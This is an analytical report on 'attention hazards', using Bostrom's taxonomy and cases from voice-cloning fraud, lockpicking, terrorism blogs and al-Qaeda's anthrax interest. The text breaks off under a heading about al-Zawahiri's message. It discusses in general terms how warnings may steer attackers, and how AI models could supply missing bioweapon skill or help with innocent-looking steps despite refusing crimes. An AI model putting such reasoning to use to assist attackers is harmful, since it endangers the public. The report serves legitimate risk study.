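# Attention hazards: when warning that a misuse is possible promotes it

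## What an attention hazard is and how it differs from other information hazards

An attention hazard is the risk someone creates by drawing attention to a dangerous possibility, even if it is already public and they give no instructions for it. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which classifies the ways true information can do harm. Biologists and AI researchers have since adopted his vocabulary because they must decide whether to speak up whenever they notice a way to misuse work in their own field.

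Suppose an engineer works on voice cloning, software that imitates a particular person's speech, at a time when few people have heard of it. She realizes that a swindler could phone a family in a relative's voice. If she tells a newspaper, phone companies may make it harder to fake a caller's number, and families may learn to hang up and call back. But the story could also give swindlers the idea. If she keeps quiet, a thief who hasn't thought of the trick may never do so, but everyone else will be unprepared for a thief who does. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) uses voice cloning to illustrate this conflict. Caution with journalists keeps attackers' attention low, but public concern may be what gets companies to build protections.

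The engineer gives the warning here, but in other cases a minister, a company or a reporter does. An attacker is anyone who would carry out the misuse, from a lone individual to a state. A defender is anyone who can make the misuse harder or less harmful, including the phone company and the grandmother who hangs up. The public includes both attackers and defenders, so someone who warns the public cannot choose which of them will hear. The engineer is considering a warning without details, meaning a statement that a misuse is possible or likely, with no explanation of how to do it.

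### Bostrom's definition and his two lists

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, "(true) information that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". This very large class includes both bomb blueprints and film spoilers. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) applies the definition to AI systems that reveal trade secrets or a person's diagnosis, which can happen without anyone intending harm.

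Two words in the definition, "risk" and "true", need care. "Risk" means only that harm may follow, so as Convergence Analysis' guide *What are information hazards?* points out, an information hazard can exist even if no harm ever comes. In the discussion beneath the guide, its author adds that he takes the definition to concern harm, not net harm. On that reading, a warning can be an information hazard and still be well worth giving. Bostrom declines to estimate how the harms of information compare with its benefits, and he thinks that in many cases people should carry on as though the hazard did not exist. The word "true" becomes a problem when a warning is exaggerated.

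Bostrom sorts the hazards twice. One list goes by mode of transfer, that is, by what passes from speaker to listener.

| Mode | What creates the risk | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | A blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, without the details | The thought that a fission reaction could make a bomb |
| Attention hazard | A pointer to a potent idea or fact, even one already "known" | Public discussion that dwells on defence against one kind of attack |
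| Template hazard | An example that others can imitate | A bad role model |
| Signalling hazard | What a statement or action reveals about the person behind it | A scholar who works on a topic full of cranks and comes to look like one |
| Evocation hazard | The manner of presentation | A vivid account of an event that would leave readers cold in dry prose |

A single warning can belong in several rows. One reader may get a new idea from the engineer's interview, while another may be reminded of something he had half forgotten. If the reporter includes a weeping victim, the article may stir feelings that a dry notice from the phone company would not. The signalling row concerns the engineer herself. Bostrom observes that able researchers avoid topics that attract cranks because they fear for their reputations, so society may go without their work on subjects that need it.

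The other list classifies hazards by effect, including damage to markets and social norms, errors of reasoning, spoiled pleasures, failures of computer systems and the dangers of technical progress in general. A warning about misuse belongs mainly under adversarial risks, as what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, in which an enemy or potential enemy obtains information, grows stronger and becomes a greater threat. The two lists classify different things, so any mode can in principle go with any effect. For example, a remark that makes a recovering alcoholic think about wine also works through attention, but the harm is temptation and doesn't involve an enemy.

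Enemy hazard is a slightly loose fit. Bostrom reserves adversarial risks for an existing contest between particular parties, and he puts technologies that many kinds of people could abuse under a separate entry, development hazard. He concedes that the border is vague. The engineer's swindlers are close to that border because nobody can name them in advance, but the phrase "potential enemy" is broad enough to include them.

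### Attention as a hazard of its own

Bostrom defines an attention hazard as a case in which the "mere drawing of attention to some particularly potent or relevant ideas or data" raises risk, which can happen even when people already "know" the ideas or data. He reasons that attackers have far more possible methods than they can examine, and that other people's worry helps them choose. The effect works through salience, which is how readily a possibility comes to mind when someone chooses among options.

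Bostrom's definition does not depend on the speaker's motives or on whether the speaker withholds the details. *Hashmarks* (2023), a proposal for testing AI systems on dangerous knowledge without publishing the answers, describes attention hazards as typically the work of well-intended people who raise awareness of something hazardous, perhaps without sharing any sensitive details. That is a fair description of the usual case, but a boastful criminal can draw attention as well as a worried scientist can. Someone who publishes a blueprint with great fanfare creates both a data hazard and an attention hazard. The testing scheme in *Hashmarks* shows how a publication can draw attention without revealing the sensitive data. It prints the questions but scrambles the answers, and the paper acknowledges that the questions alone could direct readers to particular dangerous topics.

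By Bostrom's definition, an attention hazard arises only when attention is drawn to something potent or relevant and this increases the risk. Telling a burglar about a method that never works, or one he already uses, therefore creates no attention hazard.

A common precaution against data hazards does little to prevent attention hazards. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that participants in a workshop on the subject favoured sharing general insights widely while restricting detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies. This is a sensible way to keep instructions for misuse from circulating, but it is much weaker protection against an attacker who doesn't know what to try, because a general insight about which kind of misuse to worry about would help him choose.

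Attention can do harm even without an attacker. *Bioinfohazards*, a guide by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish to handling dangerous information in biology, includes among attention hazards cases where capable people with useful ideas cause a catastrophe once they have enough attention and money. Its best example is the fear that investment in AI is moving too fast. A warning about misuse raises a narrower worry, that it will draw an attacker's attention to something the attacker would otherwise have missed.

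### Who already had the idea?

Attention hazards are harder to distinguish from idea hazards, and some writers do not separate the two. Ovadya and Whittlestone, adapting Bostrom's list to machine learning, leave out idea hazard and use attention hazard to cover attackers who had not realised that a new technology could serve them. That may be good enough for discussing how to release research, but not for deciding whether to warn, because the most common defence of a warning is that the information is already available. If true, this answers the objection that the warning gives attackers an idea, but not the objection that it draws their attention to the information.

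The test for an attention hazard is whether the audience already had access to the idea. If they did, a warning without details can only draw more attention to it; otherwise, the warning gives them the idea itself.

The same information can pose an attention hazard for one audience and an idea hazard for another. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses a virology experiment whose feasibility was "hardly a secret" to anyone familiar with the field. Most people outside the field were unlikely to connect the earlier results that pointed to it. News articles about the experiment then spelled out what it implied. Those articles posed an attention hazard for specialists but an idea hazard for everyone else. Although the earlier papers were public, access to them did not give laypeople the conclusion, which required connecting results scattered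 across them.

Which audiences a speaker should worry about depends on who the likely attackers are. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that where attackers are few and highly sophisticated, people can share an easily discovered danger widely, since such attackers probably know of it or soon will. Where attackers are many and unskilled, publicity may give them an insight that most would never reach alone, even if an expert could reach it in an afternoon. Attackers' ability to act on the information also matters. Lewis and colleagues note that the same information can be hazardous in the hands of a rogue state and harmless in those of a would-be terrorist who couldn't use it.

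Bostrom's inverted commas around "known" allow for an idea that is available in a library but that a given attacker has never come across, or that he read about ten years ago and has not thought of since. The second case is the clearest reason for a separate notion of attention hazard. The attacker already had access to the idea, so a theory that covers only secrets or recipes would not explain how a warning could affect him.

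### Five awkward cases

Bostrom rightly treats the first proof that a fission bomb works as an idea hazard, even though physicists had discussed the possibility before anyone built a bomb. The successful explosion did more than draw attention to an old idea. It showed rival governments that a bomb could be built, which they had not known, and so raised the odds that somebody else would try to copy it and succeed. Judging whether an audience already has access to information therefore means asking about the particular claim rather than the general topic, because people familiar with a topic can still learn something decisive about it.

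A thriller about a new crime can spread true information even though it is fiction. If the crime would work, an attentive reader learns that it would, whatever the novelist intended. For readers who had never imagined such a crime, the book is an idea hazard. An admired villain makes it a template hazard as well, and prose that excites people makes it an evocation hazard. If the crime is an old one that the novel brings back into fashion, the book is an attention hazard instead of an idea hazard. Bostrom's own literary example is Goethe's 1774 novel about the young Werther, after which, he writes, a wave of suicides among young men swept Europe. He classifies it under bad role models, which seems correct because readers already knew that suicide was possible.

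**News of an attack that has happened.** A report of an attack introduces the idea if the method was new and draws attention to it if the method was old. Either way, the report also provides a template, because it shows a person carrying out the attack and often describes the results, including how much attention the attacker received. A warning without details raises a possibility but gives no example to follow, while a warning that retells a past attack does provide a template. News reports and warnings are easy to confuse because both put the same subject in the headlines, but anyone using evidence about imitation to judge warnings has to account for the difference.

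Sources disagree about whether further discussion of a publicly known weakness can do harm. *Informational hazards and the cost effectiveness of open*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, holds that discussing what is already public knowledge creates no information hazard, and that attention hazard also shrinks once a subject is widely debated in public. Bostrom calls it a mistake to suppose that an idea in the public domain can do no further harm, because each new discussion can raise its salience. Esvelt goes further, arguing that every citation of a public hazard adds a little to a collective harm, and he deliberately omits the references from one paragraph of his own article.

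The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Esvelt is concerned with technical details that become easier for everyone to find, so much of what he describes is a data hazard. The post's stronger point, about saturation, is compatible with Bostrom's definition, because if everyone who might act on a weakness already has it in mind, a tenth article adds no risk and so creates no hazard. But earlier publication doesn't prove saturation. If the first nine articles appeared in a trade journal, a tenth on the evening news could still reach people who hadn't thought of the weakness.

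Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) is similar to a company's statement that its product has a dangerous ability. The forum, an industry body for AI developers, says in general terms that combining AI agents with specialised biological software may make misuse more accessible, and that the combination may have abilities that tests of either part alone would not reveal. A specialist who had already thought of the combination learns little beyond the fact that the industry takes it seriously, but a reader who had only thought about each technology separately gets the idea of combining them.

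Such statements differ from the engineer's interview in two respects. First, they carry authority. Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that an attacker may have to persuade a sceptical superior that a new capability is worth the money, and that compelling arguments from authoritative third parties make this easier. A maker's description of its own product could serve the same purpose, though a sceptic might discount it as advertising. Second, they can leave the listener with less to do before acting. Ovadya and Whittlestone add "product hazard" to Bostrom's list, meaning software that people can use directly for harm, and they associate it with attackers of minimal skill. When a warning concerns a tool already on sale, the listener may not need to look for data, because the tool does the skilled work. A statement that looks like a pure attention hazard can then bring an attacker much nearer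 to acting than the same words would about a weapon that takes a laboratory and ten years to develop.

### Exaggerated warnings

A false or partly false warning that attracts attackers falls outside Bostrom's definition, read strictly, even though it attracts them in the way he describes. He excludes false information at the start of his paper because, he says, many of the ways it does harm are obvious. For example, people who believe a carcinogenic drug is safe will take it.

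Milton Leitenberg, a scholar of biological weapons at the University of Maryland, wrote that for a decade people had "systematically and deliberately exaggerated" the risk of bioterrorism, a judgement that the Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006) endorses. If he was right, some of the best-known warnings about bioterrorism may have been too exaggerated to count as information hazards in the strict sense, however attackers responded to them.

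If a false warning could meet the definition's requirement of truth just by conveying something true, the requirement would exclude nothing, because every falsehood conveys at least the truth that somebody uttered it. Bostrom himself reasons this way in one example. He imagines Bob, who believes that everything in a certain scripture is true and comes to harm because he learns that it commands people to drink sea water. The command is foolish, but Bostrom counts the case because the scripture does contain it. Similarly, an attacker may correctly infer from an inflated alarm that officials are frightened. But this reasoning fails for Leitenberg's deliberate exaggerators, who may not have been frightened at all.

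It matters which part of a claim is false. Red mercury, supposedly a tremendously powerful explosive, does not exist. ChemEd X's *The Doomsday Scam by C. J. Chivers* (2015) describes how terrorists have sought it for decades, although scientists had said in print that there is no such thing, and the Lowy Institute reports its near-mythical standing among smugglers and arms traffickers. The stories attracted attention, but an attacker hunting for red mercury is spending his money on nothing, and his intended victims are probably safer while he keeps looking.

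The case is quite different when the weapon is real and the warning only overstates how easy it is to make. An attacker drawn in by the exaggeration may carry on because such a weapon can be made. *Hashmarks* cites militants who took an interest in biological weapons only after their enemy repeatedly voiced concern that these "can be produced simply". The remark drew them in whether or not production was simple, but the actual difficulty affected how far they were likely to get.

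Philosophers disagree about whether information has to be true. El Mawas's *Information Hazards as Activity and Content* reports that Luciano Floridi makes truth part of the definition, while Andrea Scarantino and Gualtiero Piccinini reply that computer scientists and cognitive scientists use the word without implying truth. El Mawas suggests that the word has a strict sense and a loose one. He then gives his own definition of "information hazard" as anything that works through content to hinder people in finding truth or avoiding falsehood. A false alarm is a central example under this definition, but an accurate warning that teaches a swindler a new trick would seem not to count, since the swindler ends up better informed. This usage may be useful for studying misinformation, but it would exclude the engineer's problem.

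There are good reasons for a smaller expansion of the category, to include exaggerated warnings as well as accurate ones. Both kinds reach the attacker in the same way, and the person giving a warning often cannot tell which kind it is. Years after she has to decide whether to give it, people may still disagree about whether an amateur could carry out the misuse, so a category that depends on the answer is of little use to her when she decides. Including both kinds also lets a historian ask whether a warning set off a weapons programme without first settling how difficult the weapon was to make.

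Widening the term to cover exaggerated warnings has drawbacks, though. Exaggeration can be corrected: a speaker who deletes a false claim that something is easy removes some of an attacker's encouragement without depriving defenders of anything they needed. With an accurate warning, there may be no way to reduce the encouragement without withholding something defenders need. Using one term for both can make every case look like a painful trade-off. A wider term is also easier to abuse. Crawford and colleagues complain that "Info hazard!" already shuts down discussion, for reasons that nobody may state because the reasons might be hazardous too. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that an exception for such hazards can become "a cover for selective opacity" unless a named committee applies written criteria and logs each restriction in public. If the term also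 covered claims that are merely exaggerated, anyone who thought a claim exaggerated would have a ready reason to suppress it instead of answering it.

This report uses "information hazard" in Bostrom's sense, which requires the information to be true. It uses "attention hazard" more broadly, for any warning that directs attackers to a possibility that is at least partly real, even if the warning overstates how easy, likely or destructive the misuse would be. A warning about something that does not exist, such as red mercury, is only a false alarm. Under this definition, some attention hazards are not information hazards in the strict sense. This is untidy, but requiring truth would mean leaving out warnings such as those Leitenberg complained of until experts agreed on how inflated they were.

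## The argument that a warning without details can help attackers

The case against giving a warning without details rests on five premises:

1. Some people have a motive for the misuse and part of the ability, but are not pursuing it.
2. The warning reaches some of these people, and they believe it.
3. It moves some of them to try.
4. Their trying adds to expected harm.
5. The added harm exceeds the protection that the warning brings.

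Suppose premises 1 to 4 hold for the engineer who wants to tell a newspaper about voice cloning. A few swindlers who had been forging cheques read her interview, believe it, then telephone families they would otherwise have left alone and rob them using cloned voices. The interview is then hazardous, but thousands of families may also have learned from it to hang up and call back. Concluding that she should have kept quiet therefore also requires premise 5.

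In premise 4, expected harm means the damage from each possible outcome weighted by its probability. If a warning leads ten more people to attempt a theft, each with a 2% chance of getting away with $1 million, it adds $200,000 of expected harm, even though there is about an 82% chance that all ten fail. The warning's counterfactual effect is the difference between what followed it and what would have happened without it, so attempts that thieves would have made anyway don't count.

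### Searching among many methods

Premise 3 needs the most explanation, because a warning without details doesn't teach anyone how to carry out an attack. Bostrom answers that it shortens what he calls a "vast search task", because experts who publicly worry about one kind of attack have done part of the attacker's search. He suggests that if defenders concentrate on viruses, an enemy may conclude that viral weapons are more promising than explosives or chemicals. So the better defenders become at identifying their worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions may be to an attacker.

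Suppose a thief can choose from 100 possible frauds. Only one would be profitable for someone with his skills and savings, but he doesn't know which, and he has time to look into only five. If he picks five at random, he has a 5% chance of including the profitable one. A panel of experts then publishes the names of the ten frauds that worry it most, with no hint of how to commit them. If the profitable one is on the list and the thief picks his five from it, his chance is 50%. Experts make mistakes, so suppose the list has only a 50% chance of containing it. The thief's overall chance is then 25%, five times what it was without the list. The list would be useless to him only if the experts did no better than choosing ten frauds at random, which would include the profitable one 10% of the time and leave his chance at 5%.

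This thief was going to look anyway. The list could also lead someone to start looking who had never bothered before, because five investigations may be worth the effort for a 25% chance of success but not for a 5% chance.

The effect depends heavily on how rare the good methods are. If 50 of the 100 frauds would make money, the thief has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of them by picking five at random, so no list can improve his chance by more than about three percentage points. Bostrom's argument therefore matters most for misuses where few methods work, or where a few do far more damage than the rest.

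### Feasibility, fear and prestige

A warning can also change an attacker's mind about whether a method he already knows of would work. A swindler who has heard of voice cloning may think that no mother would fall for it. If an engineer then tells a newspaper that mothers will, the swindler learns that his odds are better than he thought. He would learn this even if voice cloning were the only fraud he could attempt, so a warning can help him without narrowing his search for a method.

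A warning may also raise an attacker's estimate of how much damage or fear a method would cause. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2006), in *The Scariest Terror Threat of All*, observes that people overestimate risks that others keep talking about. A well-publicised warning can therefore increase both the fear a method causes and the fear an attacker expects it to cause. This helps attackers who want to frighten the public, but not swindlers, who prefer their victims to be calm.

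Lewis and colleagues point out that a public outcry over hazardous research creates perverse incentives for people who seek notoriety. Someone who wants to be feared may choose the weapon that experts say they dread, even if he thinks another would work better.

It is hard to tell these routes apart afterwards. According to one al-Qaeda memo, the warnings that interested the group in biological weapons also described them as simple to produce, so the warnings may also have persuaded the group that making them was feasible. Counts of copycat acts have a similar problem, because publicity draws attention to an act and also shows that someone managed it. The distinction still matters to a speaker giving a warning. Truthfully adding that the misuse is very difficult may discourage an attacker who is unsure of his chances, but the warning still points an attacker who is searching for a method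 towards one.

### "They already know"

The most popular objection to premise 1 appears in a dispute about locks. In 1851 Alfred Charles Hobbs, who represented an American lock-maker, came to London at the time of the Great Exhibition and picked two locks that, according to a newspaper quoted in Cabinet (2006), the British had thought as impregnable as Gibraltar. The historian David Churchill recounts the controversy in *The spectacle of security* (2015). Hobbs picked Chubb's lock in less than half an hour. Bramah's lock, which had stood in a Piccadilly shop window for decades beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it, took him 51 hours of work spread over 16 days. *The Times* worried that burglars would take up lock-picking too, and some journalists refused to describe his methods.

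Hobbs and Dodd replied two years later in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks*, which George Dodd compiled and Hobbs corrected sheet by sheet. They wrote that "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already know more than locksmiths could teach them. They compared the worry to timid people's earlier fear that an exposé of how London dairymen adulterated milk would instruct the milkmen, who "knew all about it before". Blaze quotes this argument at length in *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?* and reports that most people in computer security now accept it. He had angered locksmiths by publishing a weakness in master-key systems. Their trade had favored secrecy, and he cites a 1953 manual on opening safes that advised readers to destroy the book once they had mastered the art.

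Events after 1851 support Hobbs's confidence better than his reason for it. According to Churchill, he used a technique that British experts seem to have overlooked for decades, apart from one apparent attempt in 1817. If the leading lock-makers hadn't thought of it, most burglars probably hadn't either. Yet burglars don't seem to have taken it up even after the *Illustrated London News* explained it with pictures, which goes well beyond a warning without details. In 1853 Chubb's local newspaper could find no robbery in which a thief had picked a Chubb lock. The newspaper may have been loyal to Chubb, but George Price, a safe-maker who made numerous inquiries, found no case of a thief picking any good modern lock. When Price examined 36 recent safe-breakings a decade later, only two involved picking. Thieves used crowbars or copied the keys, so they had little reason to pick a Chubb even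 if they knew how.

The modern version of the dispute is about terrorism. In 2006 Schneier invited readers of his blog to invent terrorist plots, partly to mock security policies built around unlikely scenarios. He had 782 comments by the end of the month, and he also received emails accusing him of giving terrorists ideas. He answered that good terrorist ideas are "a dime a dozen". The economist Steven Levitt made a similar request in 2007, on the first day that the *New York Times* hosted his blog, and received more hate mail than he had in almost a decade. He argued in Freakonomics' *Terrorism, Part II* that terrorists already have "a virtually infinite array of incredibly simple strategies".

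Schneier and Levitt are right about what is available to an attacker, but premise 1 depends on what he notices. The treatise makes this distinction in passing when it says that milkmen knew how to adulterate milk "whether they practised it or not". Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) also make it in *Publish Your Threat Models!*, although they want companies to publish lists of what could go wrong with their products. They say that severe and obvious security flaws can go undetected for years because no attacker has bothered to look. They base this on long practice, not a count, but it carries some weight because their case would be easier to make if attackers noticed everything.

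*Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example from arXiv, a research repository with over three million submissions. For most submissions, arXiv publishes the source files as well as the finished paper, which surprises many of the people who submit them. Researchers who scanned these files found login credentials and private keys left in by mistake. Anyone could have downloaded the files from the day they were posted, but a thief had little reason to search them until someone announced that some contained secrets, even without identifying which ones. Pennekamp and colleagues conclude that researchers should amplify exposed information as little as they can, and should treat the fact that it is public as the starting point for ethical reasoning.

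Gabriel Schoenfeld, one of Levitt's critics, applied the same thought to terrorism in a passage quoted in Lead and Gold's *Open source training tips for terrorists* (2007). He recalled Zacarias Moussaoui, an al-Qaeda recruit who was struggling at a Minnesota flight school, and suggested that such a man "might have only needed scant prompting" to find an easier way to attack. This is speculation, and nobody can say whether a blog post would have changed Moussaoui's plans. But it does show that Levitt overlooked the fanatic who may be stuck on a difficult strategy even if there is an infinite array of simple ones.

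Levitt's claim also applies more narrowly than it seems to. He was writing about what he called low-grade, low-tech terror, where he thinks nearly everything works. This resembles the version of the fraud example in which half the methods work and a list hardly helps. His argument is strong there, but it has little bearing on misuses where only a very few methods could do enormous damage.

A long list of ideas also gives an attacker little help in choosing one. An attacker who read all 782 comments on Schneier's blog would have had almost as much searching to do as before. Schneier then picked a winner and called part of it inspired. His choice was probably a poor guide to what would work, because he had asked for unlikely plots. But a security ministry that announced its own winner, after a year of study by people with access to secret intelligence, would be doing exactly what Bostrom describes.

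### Whether attackers listen

One objection to premise 2 is that criminals do not read experts' reports and would not trust them if they did. Levitt made a milder version of this point in his original post, which Schneier (2007) quotes in *New York Times Movie-Plot Threat Contest*. He presumed that far more of his readers opposed terrorism than practised it. He was surely right, but the ratio matters less than it appears to, because one reader may be enough to carry out an attack.

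A warning without details is much easier to understand than a blueprint, which is useless to someone who can't follow it. The warning also fits in a headline, and people who never saw the original can repeat its main point. An attacker may well suspect that officials are exaggerating to win a larger budget, but he only has to believe them enough to think the method worth a look. If the thief in the earlier example thought there was even a 20% chance that the experts' list contained the right fraud, using the list would double his chance of success from 5% to 10%.

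### Ideas and execution

Schneier's deeper objection is that attackers never lacked ideas. "The hard part is execution," he writes. Terrorists have trouble finding recruits and coordinating them, and they make mistakes. Müller (2006), in *Some Information Is too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which he says have spread slowly because the equipment and raw materials, rather than the information, are so hard to get. His essay argues for restricting dangerous information, so he had no motive to play down its importance. In biology, Lewis and colleagues note that past weapons programmes found even highly lethal toxins too difficult to distribute to be a feasible means of mass killing for states.

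If this is right, people who know they lack the skill will not try, which counts against premise 3, and those who don't know they lack it will try and fail, which counts against premise 4.

The objection is strong for warnings about nuclear weapons, but it weakens as the misuse gets easier. A swindler who learns that voice cloning exists, for example, already has the telephone he needs to use it. Schneier himself says that some of the plots in his contest required minimal skill and equipment. The difficulty of execution can also strengthen Bostrom's argument, because much of an attacker's search is for a method that he can carry out. If execution is the hard part, a pointer to the few methods within his reach helps him more.

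Schneier also asks why, when simple plots are so easy to think of, there had been no terrorist attack in the United States since September 2001, and infers that attacks must be harder than people suppose. Levitt offers other explanations, among them that terrorists may not really be trying to generate terror. Schoenfeld's example suggests another, that the few people with a motive had fixed on difficult methods and weren't thinking about the easy ones. Any of these could explain the lack of attacks, so that lack alone can't show that attention was unimportant.

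### Switching to a method that fails

Even when a warning does change an attacker's plans, it may lead him to try something he can't do. Displacement, an attacker's switch from one method or target to another, would then reduce harm, because a group that spends five years failing at a complicated method does less damage than it would have done with a simple one. Experts tend to warn about dramatic methods, and Schneier describes the most spectacular plots in his contest as often complex and hard to carry out.

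A warning that draws attackers to a harder method can reduce the expected harm, but this depends on how much damage the new method would do as well as how likely it is to work. Suppose a swindler's usual fraud brings in $10,000 when it works, which is half the time, so his victims' expected loss is $5,000 per attempt. He reads a warning and switches to a scheme that would bring in $100,000 but works only once in a hundred attempts. The expected loss falls to $1,000. If the new scheme would bring in $10 million with the same chance of success, however, the expected loss rises to $100,000. Displacement is therefore a convincing reply when the new method is difficult and its worst result is moderate, but a poor one when success would be a catastrophe.

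It also assumes that the attacker gives up the old method and doesn't get better at the new one. If someone was doing no harm before he read the warning, all his attempts are additional. Attackers can also switch to a method that works better for them. Schoenfeld worried that a hint might lead Moussaoui from a method at which he was failing to one at which he would succeed. A speaker who hopes her warning will waste attackers' time can't control which of these happens.

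### The Goldilocks zone

The objections that attackers already know of a misuse and that they can't carry it out are each true of some attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) combine the two in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* to ask who gains most when AI researchers publish work that has harmful uses. The least capable attackers gain little because they cannot apply the knowledge, and the most capable gain little because they would have discovered it themselves. Attackers in between, in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", gain most because they are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to find it.

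The zone changes with the kind of knowledge. In the "Einstein" case, only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, so even very capable attackers gain from its publication. In the "script kiddie" case, named after novices who run attack software that others have written, using the knowledge takes almost no ability, so the zone extends down to beginners. A single publication can have several zones, because a scientific insight helps strong attackers most, while ready-made code helps weaker ones who could not have written it.

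It is a mistake to defend a publication by pointing only to the most capable attacker. A state that employs its own researchers may gain nothing from a paper on generating text, but Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all wrongdoers, most of whom have no such researchers. They also reject the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same result, and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a sensible rule for a profession, since otherwise everyone could use the excuse at once, but it can mislead when applied to a single warning. If a minister is certain to announce the danger on Tuesday, a reporter who announces it on Monday gives attackers only one extra day.

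Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about scientific knowledge, and the zone changes when a warning only draws attention to an idea. An attacker who gets no data must supply all the skill himself, so the bottom of the zone rises. The top becomes harder to locate, because an attacker who could find an idea may not have thought about it recently, and a laboratory that could build many things has more to overlook than a person who could build only a few. But a state weapons programme may employ people whose whole job is to search for ideas, and they have probably considered anything obvious. A warning may mainly affect such a programme's judgement of feasibility or expected impact.

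Many misuses require several pieces of information, and Lewis and colleagues argue that any one piece is less hazardous when more of the others remain unknown. By the same reasoning, a warning without details is most dangerous when its audience includes people who have everything they need except the idea. There may be few such people for a weapon that takes a laboratory to build, but there are many for telephone fraud.

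### When a tool supplies the skill

Software can turn a misuse that requires specialist skill into one that almost anyone can carry out. Müller takes this idea, "technique propagation", from Schneier. A few specialists who know how to cheat a payphone are a nuisance, but a program that lets anyone with a mobile phone make free calls is a serious problem. Müller thinks that if people could download and copy nuclear weapons as they do hacking software, a terrorist group would already have used one. He wrote this in 2006, when software could replace a skill only if a programmer had been able to automate it in advance.

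AI models can now give advice on tasks that nobody has automated. Defenders of the execution objection have often relied on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and find hard to write down. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than safety assessments have assumed. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who taught himself difficult chemistry, and report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a laboratory task they chose as a test case for producing dangerous viruses. Accurate guidance does not show that a beginner could complete the task, and the Norwegian is a single case of unusual determination. But those models are two years old, and their successors are much more capable.

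This lowers the bottom of the Goldilocks zone again. A person who could do nothing with a bare warning in 2020 may now be able to ask a model for the rest, if the model will answer. The warning then gives him the one thing he lacked, a reason to ask. Lewis and colleagues recommend judging information by both its present hazard and its likely future hazard, because techniques get cheaper. The advice applies to warnings too, since a newspaper article that was harmless when nobody could act on it will still be in the archive when many people can.

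AI may also make warnings matter less. An attacker who can ask a model how to carry out a plan can ask it to suggest plans, and if it does, he doesn't need experts' public warnings to shorten his search. But if the model refuses to propose crimes and still helps with steps that look innocent, a warning could give him the idea he lacks.

### Harm against protection

The lock treatise also makes an argument that doesn't depend on what rogues knew. It says that if publicity did any harm, it would be "much more than counterbalanced by good". This objection to premise 5 can succeed even if premises 1 to 4 are true. Kohnfelder and Shostack make a similar case for publishing a product's threat model, the record of what its designers thought could go wrong and what they did about it. They expect readers to call it "a roadmap for attackers", and reply that customers who have it can judge whether the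 product protects them against the threats they care about, and add defences where it doesn't.

Such benefits depend on defenders having something useful to do. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws, which a company can often fix within weeks and correct on every customer's machine by automatic update, with the master-key weakness that Blaze published, for which the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Voice cloning is even harder to defend against, since families can learn to call back but can't be protected by an automatic update. Shevlane and Dafoe cite criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and note that this exploits people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which they have good reason to keep.

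People who defend a warning by saying that attackers "already know" tend to miss that if a misuse is obvious enough for every attacker to have thought of it, defenders probably have too. Shevlane and Dafoe note that sounding the alarm is then redundant. Those who defend the warning therefore have to explain why defenders gain more from it than attackers do. Hobbs's explanation was that burglars study locks and householders don't. Levitt has a weaker case. He first said that airing ideas would let those who fight terrorism plan for them, but after being criticised he said that "we are powerless to stop" the simple kind. The remedies he suggested, such as keeping watch on people who enter on a student visa and never enrol, work equally well against plots that nobody has imagined, so it is not clear what a public list of plots would add.

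A warning can also leave defenders worse protected, because their attention is limited as well. Churchill argues that the contests Hobbs made famous kept manufacturers focused on locks while they neglected the safes the locks were fitted to. In 1865 burglars at a jeweller's shop in Cornhill, in the City of London, left the safe's lock alone, hammered metal wedges into the frame and wrenched off the door.

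## Weapons programmes said to have been prompted by an opponent's warnings

On 16 November 1997 William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense, held up a five-pound bag of sugar on ABC television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. Seventeen months later Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote in a private message that al-Qaeda had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Together, these events are the best-known case of a warning that may have given an enemy an idea. The case is unusual because it includes the attacker's own written account, whereas most others rest on guesses about what an attacker was thinking.

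### How the message came to light

The public knows of the message because Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought two used computers in Kabul for $1,100 to replace a smashed laptop. According to ArtsJournal (2004), which summarises his later article in *The Atlantic*, a thief had taken them from al-Qaeda's central office on 12 November 2001, the night before the city fell to the Northern Alliance. Al-Zawahiri had been the main user of one.

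There are good reasons to think the files are genuine. The Taipei Times (2002) reported that a US intelligence official had confirmed that al-Qaeda had apparently used the computer. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details of four years* (Cullison and Higgins, 2001) describes a letter found on it, typed in May 2001, asking the Afghan commander Ahmed Shah Massoud for an interview with a journalist named Karim Touzani. On 9 September two men posing as journalists, one with a passport in that name, killed Massoud with a hidden bomb.

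Much of the rest of the correspondence is about running the organisation. History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004) quotes al-Zawahiri demanding that a subordinate explain a $756 mobile-phone bill. The correspondence was private, so al-Zawahiri had no public to impress when he wrote about germ weapons.

### What al-Zawahiri wrote

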